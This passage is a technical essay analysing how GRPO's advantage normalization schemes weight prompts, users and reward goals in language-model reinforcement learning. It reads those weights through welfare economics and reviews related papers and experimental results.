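CurveRL had a higher average pass@64 than GRPO and MaxRL in Sun and colleagues' maths tests, but this result does not show whether invariance to relabelling was the reason. Multiplying the mean-centred advantage by $1 - F(p)$ would give Gini weights in large groups and would satisfy the Pigou–Dalton principle.

### Several goals for one answer

The problem of comparing scales also arises within a single prompt when the reward combines several goals, such as correctness, format and length. Developers commonly add the rewards and apply GRPO to the total. *Decomposer* (2026) warns that goals whose rewards vary widely can then dominate the advantage, even if the developer gave the others substantial weight. GDPO instead subtracts the group mean from each goal's reward and divides by that goal's standard deviation within the group, then adds the results and normalizes the sum across the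 batch.

Liu, Dong and colleagues illustrate the difference with two answers and two binary rewards. If one answer meets neither goal, GRPO gives the other an advantage of 0.71 whether it meets one goal or both. Before the batch-wide step, GDPO gives it 0.71 for one goal and 1.41 for both. They also say that GDPO recovers a signal from three answers with equal totals, where two answers meet the same single goal and the third meets only the other. But each answer then earns exactly one of the two rewards, so with equal weights its normalized values cancel and its advantage is still zero.

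As with prompts, equalizing variance gives extra weight to goals that almost all or almost none of a group's answers meet. A developer who assigns equal weights to two goals will therefore usually end up with unequal ones.

On the tool-calling task, a model with 1.5 billion parameters used the correct format 80.7% of the time after training with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. When Liu, Dong and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, the figure was 0%. The reward scales may explain this, because format was worth 0 or 1 while correctness ranged from −3 to 3. If half of a group's answers have the right format and nothing else differs, the mean-centred advantages are a sixth as large as in a group split evenly between the best and worst correctness scores. Dividing by each group's standard deviation makes the advantages in the two groups equal in size.

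Explicit weights did not reliably restore the intended priorities. Liu, Dong and colleagues also trained models on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit, and overlong answers became clearly more common only at 0.25. They attribute the weak effect of the smaller reductions to the length goal being much easier to meet.

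Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. Simply adding the two rewards gives a short wrong answer a score of 1, the same as a long correct one. With the conditional reward, a short correct answer scores 2, a long correct one 1 and any wrong answer 0, so brevity can no longer make up for an error. For a seven-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO, this change raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

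## From prompts to users

A scheme that weights prompts by difficulty also weights users differently if some send harder prompts than others. Suppose a training set has 100 prompts. Ninety come from a majority of users and have a pass rate of 0.6. Ten come from a minority and have a pass rate of 0.1, perhaps because these users write in a language the model handles badly. Under the mean-centred scheme, a prompt's gradient mass (the size of its push on the model) is $p(1-p)$. The majority's prompts contribute $90 \times 0.24 = 21.6$ and the minority's contribute $10 \times 0.09 = 0.9$, or 4% of the total.

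| Scheme | Minority's share of gradient mass, large groups | The same with 8 answers | Marginal weight at 0.1 ÷ at 0.6, large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-centred | 4.0% | 4.0% | 1 |
| Standard-deviation | 6.4% | 4.9% | 1.6 |
| Mean-divided | 20% | 11.6% | 6 |

The minority sends 10% of the prompts, and only the mean-divided scheme gives it more than 10% of the influence on training. With eight answers per prompt, its share under that scheme is barely above 10%.

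The minority can receive a larger share and still fall further behind. In the model with one log-odds parameter per prompt, a mean-divided step in large groups raises a minority prompt's pass rate by 84% as much as a majority prompt's. The figure is 23% for the standard-deviation scheme and 14% for the mean-centred one, so the gap between the two populations widens at first under all three. Real prompts share parameters, so the minority may also gain from training on the majority's prompts.

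None of the schemes responds to the minority's size or status. If the minority's pass rate were 0.9 instead of 0.1, the large-group shares would be 4.0%, 6.4% and 2.7%.

### Weights set by the training mix

The implied objective is an average over prompts, so whoever supplies more prompts counts for more, even before any normalization. If a developer draws training prompts from usage logs, a user who sent a hundred of them counts a hundred times as much as a user who sent one. Under the mean-centred scheme, the minority would have to supply about 23 of every 100 prompts to get 10% of the gradient mass.

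Researchers in medical AI have raised this concern about GRPO. *EQPO* (2025), a paper on clinical reasoning, argues that each population contributes to the gradient in proportion to its number of samples, so performance improves quickly for majority populations and barely improves for minorities. The argument assumes that performance starts at the same level for all populations and leaves out what one population gains from training on another's cases. A utilitarian who counted every patient equally would also choose proportional weights. *QoQ-Med* (2025) makes the same complaint about medical domains with abundant data, and rescales rewards to give rarer domains and harder questions more influence.

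The normalization can undo such corrections. *DISCO Balances the Scales* (2025) multiplies the rewards for a prompt by a weight that is larger for rarer domains. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel this weight, because it makes the advantages independent of the scale of a group's rewards, so DISCO drops the division.

### Hard prompts and badly served users

Prioritizing hard prompts helps badly served users only if they send most of the hard prompts. Suppose Ana sends two prompts with pass rates of 0.1 and 0.9, and Ben sends two with pass rates of 0.5. Each can expect one right answer. In large groups, the mean-divided scheme gives Ana's hard prompt a marginal weight of 10 and each of Ben's prompts a weight of 2. If the pass rate on Ana's easier prompt rises to 1.0, she is better served than Ben on average, but her hard prompt still has five times the weight of either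 of his.

To give priority to users, a developer would average each user's pass rates first and apply the concave function afterwards:

$$W = \sum_u g(\bar p_u), \qquad \text{weight on each of user } u\text{'s prompts} = \frac{g'(\bar p_u)}{n_u}$$

where $\bar p_u$ is the user's average pass rate and $n_u$ the number of prompts. With the logarithm and the original pass rates, all four prompts have a weight of 1, because Ana and Ben are equally well off.

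Which version is better depends on whether success on one prompt makes up for failure on another. For routine coding help, it may. But a right answer about a recipe does not make up for a wrong answer about a medicine, so in that case there is reason to consider the user's worst result as well as the average.

Prompt-level priority can also miss a disadvantaged population. Suppose the majority's average of 0.6 comes from 30 prompts at 0.1 and 60 at 0.85. The mean-divided scheme still gives heavy weight to prompts at 0.1, but three quarters of that weight now goes to prompts from the majority.

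A pass rate measures how often answers satisfy the checker, so a low one may not mean that a user is badly served. *LANG* (2026), a method for training models to reason in several languages, gives a reward of 1 only if the answer is correct, the format is right, and both the reasoning and the answer are in the language of the question. Someone who asks in Swahili and also reads English might be happy with a correct answer in English, which this checker counts as a failure. An inequality-averse scheme would then give priority to a prompt whose sender is already satisfied. The language requirement is reasonable for users who read only one language, but the pass rate does not distinguish them from users who would accept an answer in another language.

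### Equal chances and equal outcomes

A pass rate is a chance of success, so an objective that is concave in the pass rate favours equal chances. Economists have disagreed since the 1960s about whether equal chances have value in themselves. In 1955 John Harsanyi assumed that individuals and society all rank risky prospects by expected utility, and that society is indifferent whenever every individual is. He proved that social welfare must then be a weighted sum of individual expected utilities, which is linear in chances.

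Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's reasoning in 1967 with a case in which two people want a good they cannot share. By Harsanyi's reasoning, if it makes no difference which of them gets the good, tossing a coin is no better than handing it to one of them outright. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both a chance.

A similar choice arises between a model that always answers Ana correctly but never answers Ben correctly, and a model that answers each of them correctly half the time. The mean-centred scheme ranks the two models equally, in line with Harsanyi. The mean-divided scheme ranks the second higher, in line with Diamond. The standard-deviation scheme also ranks them equally, but only because each model's two pass rates add up to 1.

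Equal chances can still produce unequal outcomes. If Ana and Ben each ask one question with a pass rate of 0.5, there is a 50% chance that exactly one of them gets a right answer. This inequality matters less for people who ask often, since someone who sends a hundred such prompts will nearly always get between 40 and 60 right answers. It matters most for rare and important questions. A second attempt would help users whose first answer failed, and no weighting of prompts in training can target those users in advance.

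### One question, different wishes

Users may also want different answers to the same question. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, give the example of planning a day in Tokyo, where one person wants museums and another wants anime. Suppose that 90 people want museums, 10 want anime, and the model has no information about who is asking. If it suggests museums with probability $q$, the pass rate is $q$ for each member of the majority and $1-q$ for each member of the minority. The implied objective is

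$$0.9\,h(q) + 0.1\,h(1-q)$$

and training leads to the $q$ that maximizes it.

| Large-group objective | How often the best model suggests anime |
|---|---|
| Mean-centred ($p$) | 0% |
| Standard-deviation ($2\arcsin\sqrt p$) | 0% |
| Isoelastic, $\eta = 0.5$ | 1.2% |
| Mean-divided ($\log p$) | 10% |
| Isoelastic, $\eta = 2$ | 25% |

The standard-deviation scheme does no more for the minority here than plain accuracy does, because its weights are symmetric around 0.5 and so the policy always follows the larger population's preference. The mean-divided scheme reproduces the population's shares, but 82% of people get the plan they want, down from 90% when everyone gets museums.

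A small group size can remove this protection. With eight answers, the mean-divided weight on a never-satisfied prompt is at most 7, too little to offset a nine-to-one majority, and the best model never suggests anime. With 16 answers, it suggests anime about 6.7% of the time. The same calculation applies to wrong labels, where an inequality-averse objective preserved a mistaken answer. A minority's preference and a labelling error look alike in the rewards, so an objective that protects the preference also protects the error.

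Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, study how the penalty for drifting from a reference model changes the result. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, the trained model's probability for an answer is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Statisticians call this form logarithmic pooling. GRPO settles instead at

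$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{1 - \big(P(y) - \bar P\big)/\beta}$$

where $P(y)$ is the answer's expected advantage and $\bar P$ is the average of $P$ over the model's own answers.

For a question with two answers and groups of two, the result depends on the margin $\gamma$, the probability that the first answer wins a comparison minus the probability that it loses. The first answer's probability is at least $1 - \beta/\gamma$. If the first answer wins 60% of comparisons, the margin is 0.2. With $\beta = 0.04$, a widely used software default, and a reference model that gives each answer half the time, the exact formula gives the first answer a probability of 91%, so a 60–40 division of opinion becomes 91–9.

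In very large groups with a fixed score for each answer, the higher-scoring answer gets at least $1/(1+\beta^2)$ of the probability, or 99.8%, however small its lead. Under logarithmic pooling, a lead of 0.02 would give it only 62%. Dividing by the standard deviation causes much of this difference. As the model concentrates on one answer, the rewards vary less, so the division magnifies the remaining variation and the penalty has less effect. Vojnovic and Yun derive these results without training a model, and they leave out the cap on how far one batch can move the model.

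### Rewards for representing a range of opinion

A developer can reward a model directly for matching the spread of opinion in a population. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that subtracting the group mean from such rewards changes the objective. The test uses GlobalOpinionQA, which pairs survey questions with the answers given in many countries. The model answers as a randomly chosen adult from a given country. An answer's reward is twice the share of people who gave it, minus the fraction of the group's other answers that match it.

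Suppose opinion divides 60–40 and the group has two answers. If the answers differ, their rewards are 1.2 and 0.8, so the mean-centred advantages are +0.2 for the majority's answer and −0.2 for the other. If they are identical, they get the same reward and both advantages are zero. The penalty for repetition therefore never affects an update, and training moves the model towards the majority's answer until it gives only that answer.

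The policy-gradient identity fails because repeating an answer also lowers the other answers' rewards, and those rewards are part of the baseline. For a group of $K$ answers, the expected update follows an answer's own reward plus $\alpha$ times its effect on the others, with $\alpha = -1/(K-1)$, whereas the true gradient has $\alpha = +1$. So GRPO credits an answer for lowering the others' rewards, which is why Gao and colleagues call it a tournament. Their correction, Team-GRPO, credits each answer with the change it makes to the whole group's average reward.

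When opinion is split 60–40, their formulas predict that GRPO ends up giving the majority's answer 100% of the time for groups of two, 80% for groups of four and 73% for groups of eight. When the split is 90–10, they predict the majority's answer 100% of the time at every group size. Team-GRPO reproduces the true shares of opinion in each case.

They trained a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured the squared distance between its answers and the survey results on 510 new questions. Before this training, the model's error was 0.197.

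| Training | 2 answers | 4 answers | 8 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, mean-centred | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| GRPO with division by the standard deviation | 0.508 | 0.207 | – |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

With groups of two, GRPO made the model much less representative than it was before training. With larger groups, the mean-centred version made it slightly more representative. Dividing by the standard deviation made little difference, so the harm comes mainly from subtracting the mean, which is harmless with ordinary rewards. The result applies only to rewards that depend on the rest of the group, and the method requires the distribution of opinion in advance.

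### Telling users apart

If the model has a profile of each user, it can give the museum-goer museums and the anime fan anime. The difficulty then is how to compare rewards between people who are easier or harder to please. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, propose P-GRPO, which sorts users into clusters and keeps a running mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of all rewards in each cluster. The advantage is $(r - \mu_c)/\sigma_c$, which they rewrite as

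$$\frac{r - \mu_c}{\sigma_c} = \frac{r - \bar r}{\sigma_c} + \frac{\bar r - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

The last term is the same for every answer in a group, so it cancels on average, as a baseline does. This leaves the mean-centred scheme with one divisor for the whole cluster. Gains on different prompts within a cluster therefore count equally, and the scheme equalizes clusters in the way GRPO equalizes prompts. If Ana and Ben were each a cluster, all four of their prompts would have a weight of 2, because each person's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5.

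The worked example in Wang and colleagues' paper does not support their claim that GRPO suppresses minority preferences and that P-GRPO corrects this. In the example, three populations have pass rates of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, and GRPO's advantages have average sizes of 0.6, 0.6 and 1. With binary rewards, $\sigma_c$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ if all of a cluster's prompts have the same pass rate, so P-GRPO gives the same three values. In the example with 90 majority and 10 minority prompts, P-GRPO would give the minority 6.4% of the gradient mass, the same share as GRPO gives in large groups. The two methods differ when groups are small or when prompts within a cluster vary in difficulty.

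The experiments are more favourable. One task used MovieLens, a set of film ratings, and asked the model to pick the film a user watched next. The clusters grouped users by age, gender and occupation. The table compares the methods by an eight-billion-parameter model's accuracy and by the gap between its best-served and worst-served clusters. Stratified GRPO normalizes by cluster within each batch, and Variational Preference Learning infers each user's preferences.

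| Method | Accuracy | Gap between clusters (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 |
| Stratified GRPO | 73.7% | 11.2 |
| Variational Preference Learning | 75.3% | 23.2 |
| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 |

P-GRPO gained 3.8 points in accuracy but narrowed the gap by only 1.2 points, so most of the benefit was general improvement. Elsewhere the paper reports a smaller gain, from 63.8% to 65.8%, for choosing among four films. Random clusters did not help, which suggests that the grouping mattered. Under Variational Preference Learning the gap nearly doubled, which shows that personalization can raise the average while leaving some people further behind.

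Zhang and colleagues, who train agents that use tools on a user's behalf, identify two sources of error in normalizing rewards across users. Baseline mismatch arises because a demanding user's scores lie below the common mean, and scale mismatch arises because some users' scores vary more than others'. Both occur only when the program pools answers given to different users. In ordinary GRPO, each group contains answers to a single prompt, so if the prompt includes the user's profile, the group's statistics already come from one user's scores. Even with pooling, baseline mismatch mostly adds noise. Scale mismatch does change the weight each user's gains receive, but only by measuring everyone's gains in the same units, which a utilitarian would want if the units were comparable.

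PARPO normalizes a general quality reward within the group and a personal preference reward against the user's own history, then adds the two advantages. On ETAPP, a benchmark for personal assistants, a four-billion-parameter model scored 0.771 with the full system and 0.723 when GRPO replaced PARPO. Splitting the rewards without the user histories gave 0.725, so the histories seem to matter more than the split. These scores are averages over tasks and do not show whether the gains went to the users GRPO served worst.

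A model can ask users what they prefer instead of guessing. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) considers users with $n$ yes-or-no preferences, most of which follow the pattern of one of two clusters. A user's utility is the number of preferences that the output matches without the user having to state them, so each question removes one preference from the count. Suppose there are ten preferences, 90% of users belong to the larger cluster, and each preference departs from its cluster's pattern 5% of the time. If the model asks nothing, it follows the majority's pattern, and utility is 9.5 for majority users and 0.5 for minority users. One question brings both to about 8.1. Average utility falls from 8.6 to 8.1, so a utilitarian would not ask, but almost anyone averse to inequality would. The aversion here applies to each user's total utility, as in the user-level formula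 above.

### Protecting the worst-served population

Group distributionally robust optimization makes the distributive rule explicit. The developer divides the data into populations and minimizes the largest average loss among them, which is maximin applied to populations instead of individuals. Practical versions usually soften the rule. If $L_b$ is the average loss of population $b$, its weight is

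$$q_b = \frac{e^{\kappa L_b}}{\sum_j e^{\kappa L_j}}$$

where $\kappa$ sets how strongly the rule favours the worst off. Take failure rates as losses, so that the minority's is 0.9 and the majority's 0.4. At $\kappa = 0$ the two populations count equally despite their sizes, at $\kappa = 2$ the minority has 73% of the weight, and as $\kappa$ grows it gets everything. With mean-centred advantages, its share of the gradient mass would be 27% at $\kappa = 0$ and about 50% at $\kappa = 2$, compared with 4% when every prompt counts equally.

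*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines such a rule with GRPO. In a small study on the MATH benchmark, pass@1 on the worst group of problems was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with a standard version of the rule and 39.6% with the paper's version, which smooths the loss estimates over time. In the main experiments, the paper's reweighting raised an eight-billion-parameter model's average pass@8 from 62.0% to 67.6%.

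Those main experiments group prompts by recent pass@8, so they protect kinds of problems rather than kinds of people. It is also unclear how closely the weights follow difficulty. The loss is built from GRPO's advantages, which average zero in every group at the first update, so at that point only the drift penalty differs between groups of prompts. By the paper's definitions, the most favoured prompts had a pass@8 between 0.6 and 0.9, well above the worst, but one of its figures describes the lowest group as already solved.

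Protecting the worst group can lower average performance. In *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026), raising the weights of badly performing tasks lifted the worst task's accuracy from 30.3% to 41.9% but lowered the average from 52.0% to 43.9%. Part of the problem was that many of the worst task's prompts had all-zero advantages, so the task's share of the gradient fell short of its assigned weight. Combining the reweighting with a sampler that kept the intended proportions gave the best worst-task accuracy in both of the paper's experiments, and *Multi-Task GRPO* describes the resulting averages as competitive.

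Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO*, define groups that are closer to groups of people. They vary the same medical and financial questions by language, signs of low literacy in the subject, resources and phrasing. Without training the model, they choose a weighted mixture of standing instructions that minimizes the worst group's loss while keeping average loss on the development questions at most 0.5% above that of the best single instruction. Compared with no added instructions, average loss fell by 13.1% and the worst group's loss by 13.7%. Because these figures are so close, most of the improvement must have come from instructions that were better for everyone.

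### Evidence by language and domain

Training affects languages unequally. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) reports score changes across 18 test languages. Training on English prompts raised the English score by 6.1 and the average by 2.1, but Swahili rose by only 1.5 and Vietnamese by 0.4. The reward also mattered. After training on Swahili prompts, the average rose by 3.9 with an English reward but fell by 1.2 with what the study calls a native reward. Spanish, Russian, Thai, Bengali and Telugu showed the same pattern, while Japanese showed the reverse.

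These figures do not isolate the effect of the advantage formula. *LANG* divides by the standard deviation. *Aligning Multilingual Reasoning with Verifiable Semantics from a High-Resource Expert Model* (2025), which covers eight languages including Hindi, Polish and Korean, only subtracts the mean. Their rewards also differ, so comparing their results would reveal little about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. *QoQ-Med* and *DISCO Balances the Scales* change other parts of the method along with the domain weights.

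No published study appears to have changed only the normalization between training runs and reported the results by users' language or dialect. Gao and colleagues come closest with their comparison on survey opinions, but their reward is unusual and they report only average error. Claims that GRPO's division by the standard deviation helps or harms a particular population of users therefore rest on calculations like the one for the 90 majority and 10 minority prompts.

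## Whether the weights change the trained model

A model that answered every prompt correctly every time would maximize every objective derived so far, including average accuracy, the arcsine and the logarithm, as well as any other increasing function of the pass rate. Davis and Recht conclude that the choice of $h$ may alter the path that training takes, but is superfluous if the model is flexible enough and training finds the global maximum. They compare it to the choice between hinge loss and logistic loss, two standard ways of penalizing a classifier's mistakes. When a flat boundary can separate the two classes perfectly, both losses lead to the same boundaries, and neither is better in general.

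Training often stops well short of the shared maximum. In the software-engineering run of Decugis and colleagues, the average pass rate on the training tasks reached only 0.74. Below the maximum, the weights can affect the trained model because it lacks the capacity to solve everything, because training stops early, or because improving performance on one prompt lowers it on another.

When a model's capacity is limited, the weights can change which achievable model is best, and more training would not remove that difference. Suppose that raising a small model's pass rate on a harder prompt by one point lowers its pass rate on an easier prompt by two, so that $p_{\text{easy}} + 2p_{\text{hard}} = 1$. Average accuracy is highest when the easier prompt has a pass rate of 1 and the harder one 0, and so is the arcsine objective. The logarithmic objective is highest at pass rates of 0.5 and 0.25,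 which give 25% fewer correct answers in total.

### Prompts that learn separately

Bay and Yearick's simulation gives each of its 6,000 prompts a single parameter of its own, so the prompts don't compete for capacity or conflict with each other. Since every pass rate can rise to 1, the schemes' results can differ only because of when training stops.

On the hardest quarter of prompts, GRPO reached 0.99 and Dr. GRPO reached 0.88. The paper does not report matching the overall step size, so GRPO's larger steps could account for most of the gap. In this kind of model, if mean-centred training takes a prompt from 0.05 to 0.88, the same number of steps at twice the learning rate would take it to about 0.98.

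We can remove step size from the comparison by stopping each scheme at the same level of progress instead of the same step. Under continuous training, the log-odds of a prompt's pass rate $p$ rise at the rate $w(p)\,p(1-p)$. Suppose one prompt starts at a pass rate of 0.5 and another at 0.05, and we stop training when the easier one reaches 0.9. The harder one then has the following pass rate under each scheme.

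| Scheme | Large groups | 8 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-centred | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Standard-deviation | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Mean-divided | 0.85 | 0.80 |

With eight answers, dividing by the standard deviation hardly changes the order in which prompts improve, so the simulated gap between GRPO and Dr. GRPO is mostly a difference in speed. Dividing by the mean does change the order, and stopping training at this point would produce a very different model. If training continued, all the pass rates would approach 1 and the difference would disappear.

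### Prompts that pull against each other

Real prompts share parameters, so a step that helps one can hurt another. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, measure this with the inner product of two prompts' gradients:

$$\kappa(x, x') = \langle \nabla_\theta\, p_x,\; \nabla_\theta\, p_{x'} \rangle$$

If $\kappa$ is negative, a small step that raises the pass rate on $x$ tends to lower it on $x'$. They call this negative interference.

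They use it to explain why training for success over many attempts (pass@k) sometimes lowers single-attempt accuracy, as Walder and Karkhanis had found in code generation. The two goals never conflict on a single prompt, because the gradient of pass@k is the gradient of the pass rate multiplied by a weight that is never negative, so the conflict must come from averaging over prompts.

Let $J$ be average accuracy, and let $a(x)$ be the inner product of prompt $x$'s gradient with the gradient of $J$. This is positive if improving the prompt also helps the average. For an objective $W$ with marginal weights $w$,

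$$\langle \nabla W, \nabla J \rangle = \mathbb{E}[w\,a] = \mathbb{E}[w]\,\lVert \nabla J \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Cov}(w, a)$$

A small step along the gradient of $W$ lowers average accuracy when this quantity is negative. This happens only if improving the most heavily weighted prompts hurts the average by enough to outweigh the positive first term. Barakat and colleagues state the result for pass@k, but the algebra works for any non-negative weights, including those of all the schemes here.

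Suppose two prompts have pass rates $p$ of 0.5 and 0.05, and their gradients have lengths proportional to $p(1-p)$ and point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.8. The weights then determine which prompt improves.

| Weights | Weight at 0.05 ÷ weight at 0.5 | Easier prompt | Harder prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-centred | 1 | Rises | Falls | Rises |
| Standard-deviation, large groups | 2.3 | Rises | Falls | Rises |
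| Mean-divided, 8 answers | 3.0 | Rises | Falls | Rises |
| Mean-divided, large groups | 10 | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Pass@8 | 89 | Falls | Rises | Falls |

A ratio between about 4.2 and 6.6 would raise both pass rates. Outside that range, one rises and the other falls. A prioritarian might accept a lower average for the sake of the harder prompt. Barakat and colleagues point out, though, that many applications allow only one attempt or have no reliable checker to choose among several.

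A cosine of −0.8 between two prompts' gradients is extreme. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, measured the cosines for 4,950 pairs of prompts while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The gradients started almost unrelated and became more closely coupled during training. Interference may therefore matter more late in a run, when the model has already made the easy shared gains.

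Even when the gradients of different prompts are nearly unrelated, their small similarities add up over many prompts. This is consistent with the finding of Decugis and colleagues that tasks outside the training set improved as much as those in it. If 1,000 prompts had gradients of equal length and an average cosine of 0.01 with one another, the other prompts would contribute about ten times as much as a given prompt's own gradient to its improvement. Most of a prompt's progress would then come from what the prompts have in common, and its own weight would matter much less than in Bay and Yearick's simulation.

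### Runs in which the weights made a difference

The largest reported effects come from dividing by the mean. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* compares MaxRL with GRPO and RLOO in several settings, with one update per round of sampling so that only the objectives differ.

One experiment trained a transformer of about three million parameters to find paths through mazes, using a million different mazes, 9,000 training steps and between 4 and 128 answers per maze. RLOO with 128 answers did worse than MaxRL with 4 at every pass@k measured, and GRPO with 128 did worse than MaxRL with 16. Differences in learning speed alone are unlikely to explain these results, because GRPO and RLOO had almost no gap left between pass@1 and pass@k. Most mazes were therefore solved either nearly always or nearly never, so further training would produce few groups with both correct and incorrect answers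 to learn from.

A model with 360 million parameters was trained on GSM8K for up to 50 passes through the data. RLOO and GRPO reached their best single-attempt accuracy after about 10 passes. MaxRL improved more slowly at first, but it overtook them at around 30 passes and finished with higher accuracy. Which weights give the highest accuracy therefore depends on when training stops.

The paper conjectures that GRPO's extra weight on very easy prompts contributes to its loss of pass@k. This can't be the whole explanation, because on GSM8K pass@k also fell sharply under RLOO, which gives those prompts no extra weight. Neither method prioritizes hard prompts, which seems a more likely common cause.

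The experiments closest to ordinary practice trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 maths prompts, with 16 answers per prompt. On four maths benchmarks, MaxRL's pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the untrained model's in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. With a perfect checker to pick out right answers, MaxRL was 2.3 to 19.2 times as sample-efficient as GRPO. Its single-attempt accuracy was similar or better.

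That last result complicates the distributive reading, because if MaxRL does at least as well on average accuracy, a strict utilitarian with no special concern for hard prompts would choose it too. Equal weights raise the average fastest over a single step, but these runs suggest that they may not over a thousand steps, because the model learns things from hard prompts that help it on other prompts.

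Decugis and colleagues give a clearer picture of how the gains were distributed. They trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters on software-engineering tasks and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs and feature requests. They summarized each model by a slope $b$, which describes how fast the share of unsolved tasks falls as the number of attempts grows:

$$1 - \text{pass@}k \propto k^{-b}$$

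A low slope means that many tasks have pass rates near zero, so extra attempts reduce the unsolved share more slowly. The untrained model had a slope of 0.39. Training with Dr. GRPO lowered it to 0.34 and MaxRL lowered it to 0.37, while Power $\alpha$ with $\alpha = 2$ left it at 0.39. Under this power law, a hundred times as many attempts would cut the unsolved share to 17% of its former size at a slope of 0.39, and to 21% at 0.34.

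To explain the change, they model each task's log-odds of success, $\ell$, before and after a stretch of training:

$$\ell_{\text{after}} = \Lambda + \nu\,\ell_{\text{before}} + \text{noise}$$

The shift $\Lambda$ is the improvement that all tasks share. The stretch $\nu$ is above 1 when easy tasks improve more than hard ones. The theory, which uses only the advantage formula and the current pass rates, predicted a stretch of 1.19 for Dr. GRPO, and the fitted value was 1.23. If the shift raised one task's pass rate from 0.5 to 0.8, a task at 0.05 would reach 0.17 with a stretch of 1 but only 0.10 with a stretch of 1.23.

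The accuracy of that prediction is the best evidence that the weights themselves caused the change. Their effect appears limited, though, since both tasks in the example improve under either value. Dr. GRPO had the largest shift of the schemes compared, so a developer choosing between it and Power $\alpha$ would have had to weigh a larger shared gain against a more even one.

### A priority that changes during training

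Decugis and colleagues conclude that no fixed set of weights suits a whole run, which is why FADE shifts its priority from hard prompts to easy ones as the average pass rate $\hat p$ rises. Its gradient mass is

$$p\,(1-p)^{(1-\hat p)/\hat p}$$

which is largest when $p = \hat p$. A prompt therefore gets the strongest push when its pass rate is at the current average, whether that is 0.2 or 0.8.

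The rationale for FADE is that the model learns most from hard problems early in training, while problems still unsolved later are more likely to be mislabeled or too hard for it. In welfare terms, FADE resembles a government that gives priority to the poor until most people are comfortable, then gives priority to the comfortable. A prioritarian could accept the switch only if the people still in poverty could not be helped.

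FADE uses one average for the whole training set and cannot check whether a particular prompt is learnable or mislabeled, so a learnable prompt with a success rate of 0.05 loses influence along with the mislabeled ones. When the average is 0.8, that prompt has about 9% of the influence of a prompt with a success rate of 0.8. Under the mean-centred scheme, it would have 30%.

After training on 25,000 competitive-programming problems, FADE beat Dr. GRPO and the best fixed settings of Power $\alpha$ and AsymGRPO at every pass@k on LiveCodeBench v6. The lead cannot be attributed to the changing priority alone, because FADE also raises the penalty on failures when the model's answers become too uniform.

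### Runs in which they made little difference

Several other comparisons found small effects or none. *Magistral* found no significant difference between three ways of normalizing, but Mistral's data preparation made a large difference unlikely. Mistral sampled 16 answers to each maths problem, removed problems that the model never solved or solved too often, and then repeated the process with a stronger model. Only 38,000 of 501,000 well-formatted problems remained. If the remaining pass rates lay between 0.2 and 0.8, for example, GRPO's weights for large groups would vary only from 2 to 2.5, close to the equal weights of the mean-centred scheme.

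*ANCORA* (Yang, 2026) trains one model both to write program-verification problems and to solve them. In early exploratory runs, Yang saw no large or consistent difference between dividing by the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Yang says these runs were not a controlled comparison, and chose the mean for its mathematical properties rather than its performance. The set-up may also hide a difference, because the main experiment rewards the model for writing problems that it then solves in exactly one of several attempts. If every group had one correct answer, each scheme would give every prompt the same weight, and changing the divisor would be equivalent to changing the learning rate.

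*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* reports the most direct null result. It trained a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with four variants of GRPO, including Dr. GRPO and MaxRL, using two random seeds for each. The variants' average accuracies ranged from 0.497 to 0.537, while two seeds of the same variant differed by 0.002 to 0.018. Dr. GRPO beat the standard method on both seeds, but by no more than the variation between seeds.

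These runs lasted 80 steps with 32 questions per step, less than half of one pass through the training questions. In the MaxRL paper's GSM8K experiment, MaxRL took about 30 passes to overtake the other schemes, so a comparison this short would probably have missed the effect. The comparison does suggest that the choice of divisor matters little in short runs. In the same study, adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the untrained model's accuracy from 0.08% to 18.3%.

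### The standard deviation as a step size

Ge and colleagues instead interpret GRPO's divisor as a way to choose step sizes. An optimizer climbing a function can safely take long steps where the slope changes slowly, but should take short ones where it changes fast. A standard choice is to make the step inversely proportional to the curvature, which is the rate at which the slope changes.

They prove that the curvature of a prompt's pass rate is at most a constant times the variance of its rewards, $p(1-p)$. Within a neighbourhood whose radius is proportional to the standard deviation, the curvature is at most a constant times the standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives each prompt a step suited to its curvature. In training runs, a measure of curvature rose with reward variance across prompts at the same point in training, but the correlation was moderate,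 at 0.41.

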